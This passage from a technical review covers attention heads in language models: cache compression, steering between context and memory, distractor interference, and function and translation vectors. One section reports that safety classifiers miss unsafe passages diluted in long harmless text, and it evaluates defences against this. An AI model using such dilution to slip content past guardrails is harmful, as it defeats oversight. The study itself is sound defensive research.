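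Disabling the heads active at each step did more damage than disabling the same average number of fixed retrieval heads or random heads. The experiment's design favours this result, because a first pass has already identified the heads attending to the right token.

The figures are also weaker evidence against fixed sets than Lin and colleagues suggest. The overlap between the active heads and the 20 best fixed heads was 0.35, and it dropped to 0.124 when they enlarged the fixed set to 100. They conclude that even a broad fixed set leaves out most active heads. But with 13 active heads and 100 fixed ones, this measure cannot average more than 0.13, even if the fixed set contains every active head. A value of 0.124 implies that the fixed set contained at least 12 of the 13 on average. A method that protects 15 per cent of this model's heads, about 150, could therefore cover nearly all the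 active ones if it ranks them well. The criticism is stronger for very small sets.

Lin and colleagues also compared choosing new heads at each step with using a fixed set. In each case, five heads picked out passages from the prompt, and the model answered from those passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing new heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for fixed heads and about 0.37 for random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads scored higher, at 0.539 compared with 0.499, and in three other models the difference was below 0.02. They suggest predicting the active heads from the model's internal state and fetching only those heads' keys and values. This would mainly save GPU memory, because the system would still have to store every head's cache somewhere in case it was needed later.

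*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) locates the change more precisely. It scores a head by its strongest attention to any one position, excluding the attention sinks and the most recent tokens, and ranks the heads by this score over the whole answer. Scores at the last token of the prompt predict that ranking poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. The correlation rises to 0.77 at the first token of the answer. Code is an exception, because an answer usually opens with about five formatting tokens. For code, the correlation is only 0.41 at the first token but 0.77 at the first token with real content.

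They conclude that the important heads are fairly stable across content tokens. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the two studies use different measures. A head can attend strongly to the text throughout an answer but point at the exact next token only occasionally.

PeekKV therefore lets the model write up to the first content token with the full cache, and only then compresses it. It divides the budget among the key-value heads by the scores at that token. Within each head it keeps the tokens whose removal would change the output most. If a head gives a token weight α and value v, and its output is o, removing the token changes the output by exactly:

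α / (1 − α) · (o − v)

With a tenth of the cache on texts of 16,000 tokens, PeekKV scored 89.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93.9 for the full cache and 81.6 for the best rival, a version of HeadKV. Most of the gain came from choosing the heads at the right moment. Taking the token scores from the prompt instead lowered the result by 0.6 points, and taking the head scores from the prompt as well brought the total loss to 11.2 points. On Mistral-7B, PeekKV led the same rival by only one point and was behind on writing code (31.1 against 36.6). Go and Park leave to future work conversations with several turns, where a peek at one answer gives little guidance about the next question.

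### Roles or importance scores?

Knowing what retrieval heads do seems to have helped mainly by showing people how to measure which heads matter. Xiao and colleagues compared ways of choosing heads in Mistral-7B. Ranking heads by their attention patterns, as RazorAttention does, worked clearly worse than training gates on the same passkey texts, so the label "retrieval head" is a poorer guide than a direct measurement of what the model loses. But training the gates on ordinary text also worked worse than using passkeys. A model can predict most ordinary words from the last few lines, so ordinary text rarely shows which heads the model needs for words that depend on distant text. Without knowing about retrieval heads, researchers would have had less reason to try passkeys.

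PeekKV goes further and assigns no roles to heads, yet it usually does better than HeadKV, which profiles each model's heads in advance. It still needs a separate score for each key-value head.

In *Distance-KV*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also drop the division between retrieval heads and other heads. They found that many heads retrieve well at some distances and badly at others, so they decide separately for each head and each stretch of 128 tokens whether to keep the cache. The training starts from retrieval scores and uses synthetic retrieval questions, so the method still relies a good deal on research on heads. At 128,000 tokens it cut the cache of Llama-3.1-8B by 65.4 per cent and made text generation 1.66 times as fast. With this method the model scored 71.6 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 74.0 with the full cache and 67.1 with DuoAttention, which kept more of the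 cache.

Their ablations separate the contributions of heads and distances. All versions keep the same amount of cache and had the same amount of training:

| What the retention pattern can depend on | Score at 128K tokens |
|---|---|
| Head and distance | 63.7 |
| Head and distance, with the distances shuffled within each head | 54.7 |
| Head only | 44.5 |
| Distance only | 12.7 |

Ignoring the differences between heads is much worse than ignoring distance. The shuffled version keeps the wrong stretches of text but still beats the version that keeps or drops whole heads, so about half the benefit of adding distance comes from letting a head keep part of its cache.

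KVzip comes closest to a method without head roles. It scores cached entries by how much they help the model reconstruct the text, which is itself a copying task. Ma and colleagues found that KVzip with 2,048 entries scored 57.1 on texts of 32,000 tokens, while the other three compression methods scored between 12 and 15. At 128,000 tokens, KVzip's score fell to 8.5. Shang and colleagues tested a variant that fixes the importance of each head in advance, which scored 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B at that length. The variant got zero on every needle test there but up to 100 on Qwen2.5-7B, so its low score on Llama looks more like the result of an unsuitable setting than a weakness of the method. Neither group compared standard KVzip with DuoAttention at equal memory.

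## Making a model follow its context or its memory

Protecting retrieval heads from compression preserves an ability the model already has. Strengthening or weakening heads while the model runs might also correct its mistakes, particularly when it has two sources for an answer and uses the wrong one. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris" from training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The source the model should use depends on the situation. A shop that puts this week's prices in the prompt wants the model to follow its context, but a user whose search results contain a planted falsehood wants it to rely on memory.

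Context can also mislead a model without contradicting anything it knows, for example by mentioning the answer to a different question.

### Removing memory heads or context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used the example of Paris and Rome to find where the conflict arises. In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL, blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to the false answer made the remembered answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country in the same sentence made that answer less probable. The model apparently recalls "Paris" from its representation of France and copies "Rome" directly. Different heads seemed to do the recalling and the copying, and Jin and colleagues called them memory heads and context heads.

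Their method, PH3, removes the heads that favour the unwanted answer. To make a model follow its context, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the conflicting prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a placeholder, run the model again and save the outputs.
3. Return to the original prompt and give one head its output from step 2, while all other heads keep theirs from step 1. The head's score is the resulting fall in the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", measured in probability.
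4. Set the heads with the most negative scores to zero, since these hold "Rome" back. A development set determines how many to remove.

A similar score identifies the heads to remove when the model should rely on memory. With PH3, eight models with up to 13 billion parameters answered 93.7 per cent of questions about capitals from memory, up from 49.7 per cent. When PH3 was used to make them follow the prompt instead, they answered 88.8 per cent from the prompt, up from 50.3 per cent.

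PH3 improved on a plain instruction mainly when the gowas to make the model answer from memory. Telling Llama-2-7B to ignore the context lowered its answers from memory from 46.3 to 36.0 per cent, while PH3 raised them to 98.1 per cent. Telling it to follow the context worked almost as well as PH3 (96.6 against 97.4 per cent). None of the eight models had been trained to follow instructions, so a modern chat model might need PH3 less. The baselines did not include pruning random heads. Jin and colleagues also did not measure how the pruning affects other abilities, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

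### Contrasting the model with a weakened copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, left the model intact and used its heads to make a deliberately worse copy. They ranked heads by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, masked the top ones, and compared the predictions of the two versions at every token:

log p(token) = (1 + α) log p_base(token) − α log p_masked(token) + constant

The formula favours tokens to which the intact model gives a higher probability than the masked copy does. In the main version, α is the entropy of the intact model's prediction, so the correction is stronger when that prediction is less certain. For example, if the intact model gives "Rome" and "Paris" 50 per cent each, α is 0.69. If the masked copy gives them 20 and 80 per cent, the formula raises "Rome" to 72 per cent.

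Context-aware decoding (CAD), an earlier method by Shi and colleagues, uses the same kind of contrast but makes the weaker version by leaving the document out of the prompt. It requires no knowledge of heads, so it is the right baseline for DeCoRe. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two masking columns show the model's performance with ten heads disabled and no contrast.

| Task | Unchanged | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random heads masked | DeCoRe | CAD |
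|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on documents with altered answers (NQ-Swap) | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Questions on ordinary documents (NQ-Open) | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Factual consistency of news summaries (XSum) | 47.6 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Multi-step questions on documents (MuSiQue) | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Unusual endings for familiar phrases (MemoTrap) | 65.9 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 74.1 | – |
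| Checkable instructions, such as a minimum length (IFEval) | 70.2 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 68.4 | – |
| Trivia without documents (TriviaQA) | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 56.4 | – |

When the answer is in a document, masking retrieval heads hurts performance far more than masking random heads, which supports the method's premise. But masking 10 to 70 retrieval heads left accuracy on MemoTrap within three points of the original, so it is unclear why contrasting with the masked copy improves accuracy there.

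On NQ-Swap, the closest of these tasks to the Paris and Rome example, CAD beats DeCoRe by eight points. DeCoRe is more useful when the prompt has no separate document to leave out, as in MemoTrap. Both methods compute two predictions for every token. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat DeCoRe on some tasks. For example, ITI, which shifts the outputs of selected heads, beats it on a test of popular misconceptions.

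### Detecting unsupported answers

PH3 and DeCoRe intervene on every answer, although most answers may not need it. *ReDeEP*, by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), first tries to detect when a model is departing from a document that a search system has put in its prompt. It combines two scores:

- The external context score measures how well a copying head's reading matches what the model writes. It takes the tenth of the document's tokens that the head attends to most, averages their final-layer vectors, and calculates the cosine similarity with the vector at the current token.
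- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward part changes the predicted next token. Feed-forward parts store much of what a model learned in training, so a large change in a late layer suggests that the model is drawing on memory.

The detector adds the weighted knowledge scores and subtracts the weighted context scores. Sun and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsupported answer above a randomly chosen supported one. On the dataset RAGTruth, the version that works on chunks of text reached 0.746 for answers by Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.729 for the best alternative. On a second dataset, Dolly, the scores were 0.795 and 0.711.

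The link to copying heads is weaker than the description suggests. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores for supported answers than for unsupported ones, so nearly every head carries some of this signal. The size of the difference correlated with how strongly a head copies, but the coefficient was only 0.41. An intervention provides better evidence. Adding noise to the attention of copying heads raised the loss on supported answers more than adding noise to other heads did.

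When the detector's score for a token passes a threshold, a companion method, AARF, multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above one and the output of the late feed-forward layers by a number below one. Sun and colleagues had found that the model more often lost the information its heads had picked up than failed to attend to it, which is a reason to strengthen the heads' output rather than change their attention. With GPT-4o as judge, the answers were somewhat more truthful than those of the unmodified models. But AARF changes the heads and the feed-forward layers at once, so this comparison can't show how much the heads contributed.

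### Heads that change sides

These methods all assume that a head's role stays the same from one prompt to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) show in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that it often changes. They tested Gemma-2b with a single sentence stating a falsehood and with a persuasive paragraph supporting the same falsehood. Disabling head 3 in layer 9 raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Of the four heads with the largest effects with the sentence, two had the opposite effect with the paragraph.

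Disabling too many heads at once also weakened the effect. Given a false paragraph, the model assigned the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Disabling the best head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24. Disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though disabling each of them alone had helped.

Li and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer and can both recall facts and copy by induction. The first head is a previous-token head. The second attends with strength C₁ to the token that induction should copy and with strength C₂ to the subject of a fact. It copies with strength C₃ and recalls with strength C₄. The model gives the remembered answer if:

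exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

Suppose two heads together make a model copy from its context instead of recalling a fact. Disabling either head stops the copying, so testing one head at a time marks both for removal. But once the first head is removed, the second recalls the fact instead of copying. Removing both therefore disables the recall that the intervention was meant to strengthen.

Their method, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by fixing the correction before anything changes:

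1. Scale each head's output up or down on four examples that cover several kinds of conflict. Discard any head that makes the wanted answer less probable in one of them, and keep the best few (five, for example).
2. Run the model normally and save the outputs of these heads.
3. Run it again and add a positive or negative multiple of the saved outputs to what the same heads now produce. A validation set determines the multiples.

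In the two-layer example, the second run subtracts what the second head wrote while it was still copying, but keeps the head's new output, which is the remembered fact. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact when the model should rely on memory. The one-run version is JuICE without the first run.

| Method | Gemma-2b, no conflict | Gemma-2b, false sentence | Gemma-2b, false paragraph | Llama-2-7B, no conflict | Llama-2-7B, false sentence | Llama-2-7B, false paragraph |
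|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuICE with one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE almost completely cancels the effect of the false context, and a good part of that comes from the second run. In PH3's favour, it matches JuICE on Llama-2-7B when the context is a false sentence. PH3 selects heads on prompts of this form, so it matters less there that a head has several roles. JuICE also depends on finding heads that act consistently. The objection is therefore a reason not to label heads as memory heads or context heads from one kind of prompt, but a much weaker reason not to intervene on selected heads.

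JuICE can also make a model follow its context. On five tasks that test this, it raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 43.4 to 66.8, compared with 55.6 for PH3 and 51.2 for CAD. Over two-fifths of that gain came from one task, giving proverbs an unfamiliar ending. On NQ-Swap, JuICE scored about the same as CAD with Llama-3-8B (35.3 against 34.7) but much higher with Llama-2-7B (49.5 against 29.8). These were again base models, so the instruction is a weak baseline.

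### A distracting answer in the prompt

When a language model reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true but makes "Tokyo" more probable as the next word. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment in 2025. They found attention heads whose removal reduces it, and these heads seemed to differ from one kind of fact to another. If so, anyone wanting to prevent the effect would need to find a separate set of heads for capitals, colours, tools and so on.

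Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this on 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each head a trainable switch and searched for the heads whose removal most restored the right answer's lead over the distractor. From each search they kept the top 80 of 1,024 heads. Recovery is the improvement in the lead divided by the loss the distractor caused, so a recovery of 1 means that the intervention exactly reversed the loss.

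| Heads disabled | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Chosen on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Chosen on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Chosen on the same family of relations | 1.31 |
| Chosen on the same family, without the heads from the mixture | 0.96 |
| Rarely chosen in any search | 0.08 |

Random heads, including random heads from the same layers, had effects near zero or negative. Of the 80 heads found using the mixture, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. The results of those searches differed mainly because each search added some heads of its own to a common core. The common set also harmed the model's recall of facts less than sets chosen on a single relation when there was no distractor.

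A recovery of 1.46 leaves the right answer further ahead of the distractor than it was before the distractor appeared. That could be a problem when the word in the prompt is the right answer. Zheng and Shi found no notable damage on simple few-shot tasks such as correcting spelling and translating, but they leave to future work the task of answering questions about retrieved documents, where the model should copy.

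Zheng and Shi also found that the effects of different groups of heads roughly add up, whereas Li and colleagues found that individually helpful heads can work against each other. The selection methods may explain the difference. Zheng and Shi trained all the switches together, which favours heads that work well in combination, while Li and colleagues ranked heads one at a time.

### Irrelevant text that offers no answer

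A prompt can also weaken the correct answer without suggesting any answer itself. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Copying heads are an obvious possible cause, since they carry words from the irrelevant sentence to the position where the model predicts the answer.

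Copying heads seem to cause little of the interference from irrelevant text. Kukreja and colleagues picked the eight strongest copying heads in each of five models and blocked their attention to an irrelevant sentence added to the prompt. In four models this changed the right answer's logit by 0.011 or less, and in the fifth it raised it by 0.105. When the added sentence stated the answer, the same intervention lowered the logit in four of the five models, by up to 0.133. The intervention therefore reduced useful copying more than it reduced interference.

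Zheng and Shi got large effects partly because they disabled ten times as many heads. With 20 heads, their mixed search recovered only 0.21 of the loss. They also measured the right answer's lead over a distractor, which grows if the distractor becomes less probable, even if the right answer becomes no more probable.

Kukreja and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible by multiplying each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the fall in its direct contribution to the right answer. They call the top scorers intrusion heads. The irrelevant words reduce these heads' contribution to "Berlin" by drawing attention away from the question, not by suppressing that answer directly.

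Stopping the heads from attending to the added text corrects this, because the softmax hands the freed attention to the other tokens. If a head spends a share a of its attention on the added text, and P and U are the parts of its output that come from that text and from everything else, its output changes by:

−P + a/(1 − a) · U

With half the attention on irrelevant text, the mask removes P and doubles U.

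Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten heads per model, leaving out any that also retrieve useful context. They then masked these heads on four other tasks in four models. On average, this recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to distractors, ranging from 48.5 per cent on multi-document questions to 63.3 per cent on medical abstracts. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful context, recovered only 30.5 per cent.

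Here, knowing which heads copy helped mainly by showing which heads to leave unmasked. Applying the mask requires knowing where the context begins and ends, but not which passages in it are relevant. A search system that could identify the irrelevant passages could delete them instead. The mask is therefore most promising when useful and useless passages arrive together, unsorted.

### Finding an unsafe passage in a long text

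Safety classifiers, also known as guardrails, check a language model's input or output. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 classifiers on unsafe passages hidden in harmless text. As the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the whole text, the share fell by only 18 points, so most of the failure comes from harmless text diluting the unsafe passage.

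Chen and colleagues searched six classifiers for heads that attend much more strongly to each token of an unsafe passage than to each token of the surrounding text, at every length. They took the top 5 per cent and multiplied these heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 and 8. The share of unsafe texts caught rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered the share by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This clearly shows that strengthening retrieval heads can improve performance on a useful task, not just that removing them does harm.

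The gain is modest, though. Showing the classifier only the unsafe passage raised the share from 47.8 to 70.2 per cent. The experiment also relied on knowing where the unsafe passage was, which a classifier has to find out. For practical use, Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened the heads' attention without specifying where to direct it. They divided the attention scores by a number τ below one before the softmax. With τ at 0.5, a token that had twice the weight of another gets four times its weight.

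Chunking, which requires no knowledge of heads, splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one, and flags the text if any piece is unsafe. Both methods used settings that depended on the length of the text. Over five tests, sharpening raised the average score by 12.6 points and chunking raised it by 21.8. Sharpening takes little more computation than the original classifier, while chunking has to process more text. Sharpening might be preferable when computation is limited, but chunking is otherwise the better choice.

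### New facts, new formats and new models

Intervening on heads is much more useful if people don't have to search for new heads for every kind of question. Jin and colleagues chose heads using only questions about capitals, then tested them on other facts. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory when the prompt contained a false statement.

| Facts | GPT-2 XL, unchanged | GPT-2 XL, PH3 | Llama-2-7B, unchanged | Llama-2-7B, instruction | Llama-2-7B, PH3 |
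|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2 | 97.9 | 46.3 | 36.0 | 98.1 |
| Official languages | 42.2 | 74.4 | 18.8 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| Countries | 37.2 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Continents | 41.5 | 53.1 | 30.9 | 77.4 | 90.5 |

PH3 raises the percentage for every kind of fact, and the resulting percentage is highest for capitals. For countries and continents, the gain in GPT-2 XL is much smaller than for capitals, and in Llama-2-7B PH3 loses much of its advantage over an instruction.

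Li and colleagues tested PH3, whose heads were selected using only capitals and single false sentences, on other facts and formats. In Llama-2-7B, it scored 74.0 per cent on company headquarters with a single false sentence, close to the unchanged model's 75.2 per cent with no false statement. With a false paragraph, it scored 90.2 per cent on capitals but only 12.1 per cent on company headquarters. JuICE, whose heads were also selected using only capitals but in several formats, scored 73.6 per cent on that last test. In Gemma-2b, PH3 scored only 22.4 per cent on headquarters even with a single false sentence. Varying the format during selection therefore seems to matter at least as much as varying the facts, though Zheng and Shi's results suggest that a mixture of facts also helps to limit side effects.

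Reusing heads in a different model is harder. Head 3 in layer 9 of one model has no counterpart in an unrelated one, so the generalisation across models that Jin and colleagues describe is that the same search works in each model. The same is true of JuICE, the intrusion heads and the common core for entrainment, which Zheng and Shi also found in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Related models are a partial exception. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers with the underlying base models and found that the rankings of heads correlated at 0.74 or more. Classifier training had mostly strengthened existing retrieval heads. A set of heads from a base model is therefore a reasonable starting point for models trained from it, but a similar attention pattern does not guarantee that an intervention will have a similar effect.

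These methods may also help larger models less. Most of these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. DeCoRe is the exception. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3, its gains fell from 5.5 to 3.7 points on NQ-Swap, from 18.5 to 4.2 on the consistency of summaries, and from 4.6 to 0.5 on multi-step questions about documents.

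## Steering tasks and meanings with the outputs of heads

Rescaling or removing a head changes how much it contributes to an answer, but what it contributes still comes from the current prompt. Researchers can also record the outputs of heads on one prompt and add them to the model's activations on another. The model may then perform a task that isn't mentioned in the second prompt.

### Building a function vector

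Suppose we want a model to answer "hot" with "cold", without giving it an instruction or any examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, do it like this:

1. Write many prompts that each list pairs of opposites and end with a new word. Keep those that the model completes correctly, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. Average each head's output over these prompts.
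3. Select the heads with the highest function vector scores over many tasks. The selection is the same for every task.
4. Add up the selected heads' averages. The sum is the function vector for opposites.
5. Give the model a new word and add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals, plurals and translation into French. The prompt was either a word by itself or a list of examples with shuffled answers.

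| Model | Heads used | Word alone (%) | With vector (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 10 of 448 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right after seeing ten proper examples, so these figures show how much of its few-shot performance the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, given the word alone, GPT-J reached 46.1 per cent and Llama 2 reached 74.2 per cent.

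Choosing heads helped a good deal. The obvious alternative, adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer, raised GPT-J's accuracy on single words only to 9.5 per cent, though it reached 79.5 per cent with shuffled examples. But the low starting scores don't show how well the model could do with an instruction, because a word by itself doesn't indicate which task to perform.

The vector also works in ordinary sentences, even when the wording calls for a different answer. The vector for opposites made GPT-J complete "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with the opposite of x 52.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent without it. The vector for French made the model complete "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

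Function vectors seem to start a computation that the remaining layers have to carry out, rather than simply making likely answers more probable. The vector for capitals does decode to tokens such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But when Todd and colleagues built a vector that matched the 100 most probable tokens decoded from the vector for opposites, it scored only 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 for the real one. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers.

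There are other ways to choose the heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head's output on a task departs from a predicted average. This requires one run per prompt and no shuffled examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the original method from prompts with examples to other kinds of task prompt.

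### Changing the word or the language

Averaging the outputs of heads over many prompts removes the content of each prompt and leaves what they share, which is the task. Feucht and colleagues wanted to move a particular meaning, so they copied the outputs from a single prompt instead. They used two prompts, each of which gave Llama-2-7b five example translations and a word to translate. One prompt was for translating Spanish to Italian and ended with the word for "child", and the other was for translating Japanese to Chinese and ended with a different word.

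Researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the Spanish-Italian prompt and put them in the same place in the Japanese-Chinese prompt, repeating this for every token of the answer. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8 per cent of the model's heads.

When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model still translated the German word in its prompt, but into English instead of Russian.

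Concept heads can set the word and function vector heads the language, but how well this works depends on the languages. Function vector heads from the Spanish-Italian prompt did not make the model answer the Japanese-Chinese prompt in Italian. Concept heads worked least well between French-English and German-Russian, where function vector heads worked best. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted an answer as right if it contained the expected word or was part of it.

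### Translating sentences without an instruction

Translating a sentence is harder to study, because the answer has many tokens and can be in the wrong language or have the wrong meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads behind the output's language and those behind its meaning in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They tested translation in both directions between English and ten other languages, ranging from French and Chinese to Swahili and Wolof.

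Their clean prompt contains five sentences with translations, then a sixth sentence to translate, and no instruction. They corrupt it in two ways:

- To find language heads, they replace the example translations with correct translations into other languages. The prompt still demonstrates translation, but no longer shows which language to use.
- To find translation heads, they replace the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The prompt still shows which language to use, but no longer demonstrates translation.

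They then score each head by activation patching, inserting its average output from clean prompts and measuring how much this raises the log-probability of the correct next token.

This requires choosing a token at which to measure the rise. If the model has already written "Peu après le début", the prompt hardly needs to show that the answer should be in French. For each position i in the correct translation y, Lasnier and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions after the clean and corrupted prompts, given the same earlier words of the translation. They choose the position where the predictions differ most:

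i* = argmaxᵢ KL( P(· | clean, y before i) ‖ P(· | corrupted, y before i) )

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The choice of rule mattered less than one might expect. Simply using the first token picked out the same two top language heads in Gemma-3-4B, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma translated about equally well under steering whichever rule was used. Smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

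Only about five to ten heads stood out for either aspect, and they were largely the same in all directions. The two aspects mostly involved different heads. Of all the heads in the top 5 per cent of at least one ranking, 13 per cent were in the top 5 per cent of both, so each top group shared just under a quarter of its heads with the other.

To steer the model, Lasnier and colleagues gave it only the sentence to translate, between a "Q:" and an "A:". At every token of the answer, they added the average outputs of 1 per cent of the heads from each ranking, each at its own layer. When translating out of English, Gemma-3-12B scored an average of 34.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 37.5 without steering when given an instruction that named the two languages.

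On average, then, steering worked almost as well as the instruction. The paper describes the steered model as matching or outperforming the instructed one, which slightly overstates this result. The clear exception is the smallest Gemma (270 million parameters), where steering did much better because the model is too small to follow instructions reliably. These were again base models, so the instruction is a fairly weak baseline.

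Both groups of heads contributed. With translation heads alone, the 12-billion-parameter model often translated an English sentence well, but into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With language heads alone, it sometimes answered a whole sentence with "Vrai" ("True"). The separation is only partial, since in three of the five examples that Lasnier and colleagues print, language heads alone were enough for a good French translation.

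They used random heads as a control when disabling heads, but not when steering. With 1 per cent of the language heads disabled, the model could not keep to the target language when translating out of English, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. When translating into English, it stayed in English whichever group of heads they disabled, but the translations got worse, especially when they disabled the translation heads. English seems to be the model's default, which may also explain why Feucht and colleagues could switch an answer to English more easily than to Italian.

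Translation vectors work across directions, which is the most useful finding for reuse. A translation vector from another pair of languages, combined with the language vector for the desired target, usually did about as well as the vector from the correct pair. Wolof was an exception, probably because the model writes it poorly. The similarities between vectors are consistent with this transfer. Translation vectors from different directions mostly had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9, while language vectors were similar mainly when the target language was the same. The language vector for French decoded to tokens such as "Québec" and "France".

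The translation vector is an average over hundreds of sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of the one the model is about to translate. It must carry something closer to the task of preserving meaning, which means both kinds of vector here are function vectors. By contrast, the outputs that Feucht and colleagues moved from a single prompt carried the meaning itself.

Function vectors don't work so easily in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that its function vectors, built from 16 to 80 heads, failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. Lasnier and colleagues succeeded with the same model family. They added each head's output at its own layer for every generated token, whereas the original method adds the sum of the heads' outputs at one layer. This could explain the different results, but nobody appears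 to have compared the two procedures on these models.

### Translation heads and other abilities

If heads that help with translation also help with other tasks, steering them could have side effects. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, found evidence of such overlap in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They propose that a model translates by converting a sentence into features that aren't specific to any one language, then using those features to write the sentence in the target language.

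To find the heads, they kept a correct translation fixed and swapped the source sentence for an unrelated one. They estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the translation when given the right source. Unlike Lasnier and colleagues, they changed the content and left the examples intact, so the heads they found may carry the meaning more than the task. The most widely shared of these heads ranked among the top 20 in all 56 translation directions between eight languages.

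For each target language, Brinton and colleagues disabled the ten heads that most favoured the right translation. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads from the same layers. On multiple-choice questions in a single language, disabling the same ten heads also narrowed the right answer's lead over a wrong one by more than disabling random heads did. Judgments of grammar suffered less. Lasnier and colleagues measured only translation, so their results don't show whether the steered model would still answer other questions normally.

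Both studies support the separation of language from meaning. Brinton and colleagues predicted 93 per cent of the variance in Llama's BLEU scores by adding one number for the source language and one for the target, with no term for the particular pair. We would expect this if translation vectors taken from one translation direction also work in others.

Their practical improvement came from training rather than from heads. Fine-tuning Llama on mostly Xhosa text, with no translations, raised its BLEU score for Xhosa-to-English translation from 16.8 to 24.8, compared with 24.9 after fine-tuning on paired translations.

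### Arithmetic with meanings

Concept heads can also help to read a model's activations. A well-known property of word vectors is that Athens − Greece + China comes out near Beijing. This works only moderately well with the activations of Llama-2-7b, perhaps because they also record spelling, grammar and much else. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads as a filter. They multiplied each head's output and value matrices, O and V, and added up the products for the 80 top concept heads:

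L = Σ O V

They then did the arithmetic with Lx instead of the activation x. The right word was the nearest neighbour 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for raw activations. On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model given five examples. The same procedure with token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding.

In most tasks, the top 80 heads did better than the control, which used all heads. The exceptions were adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Opposites can't work at all, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back. The test was also easier than finding a word in the whole vocabulary, since the candidates were only the words in each task's dataset.

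This is a way to analyse activations, not yet a way to steer the model. Feucht and colleagues did not put the results back into the model to see whether it would write "Beijing". But a filter that separates meaning from spelling could help someone build a steering vector that changes one without changing the other.

### Turning down toxic words

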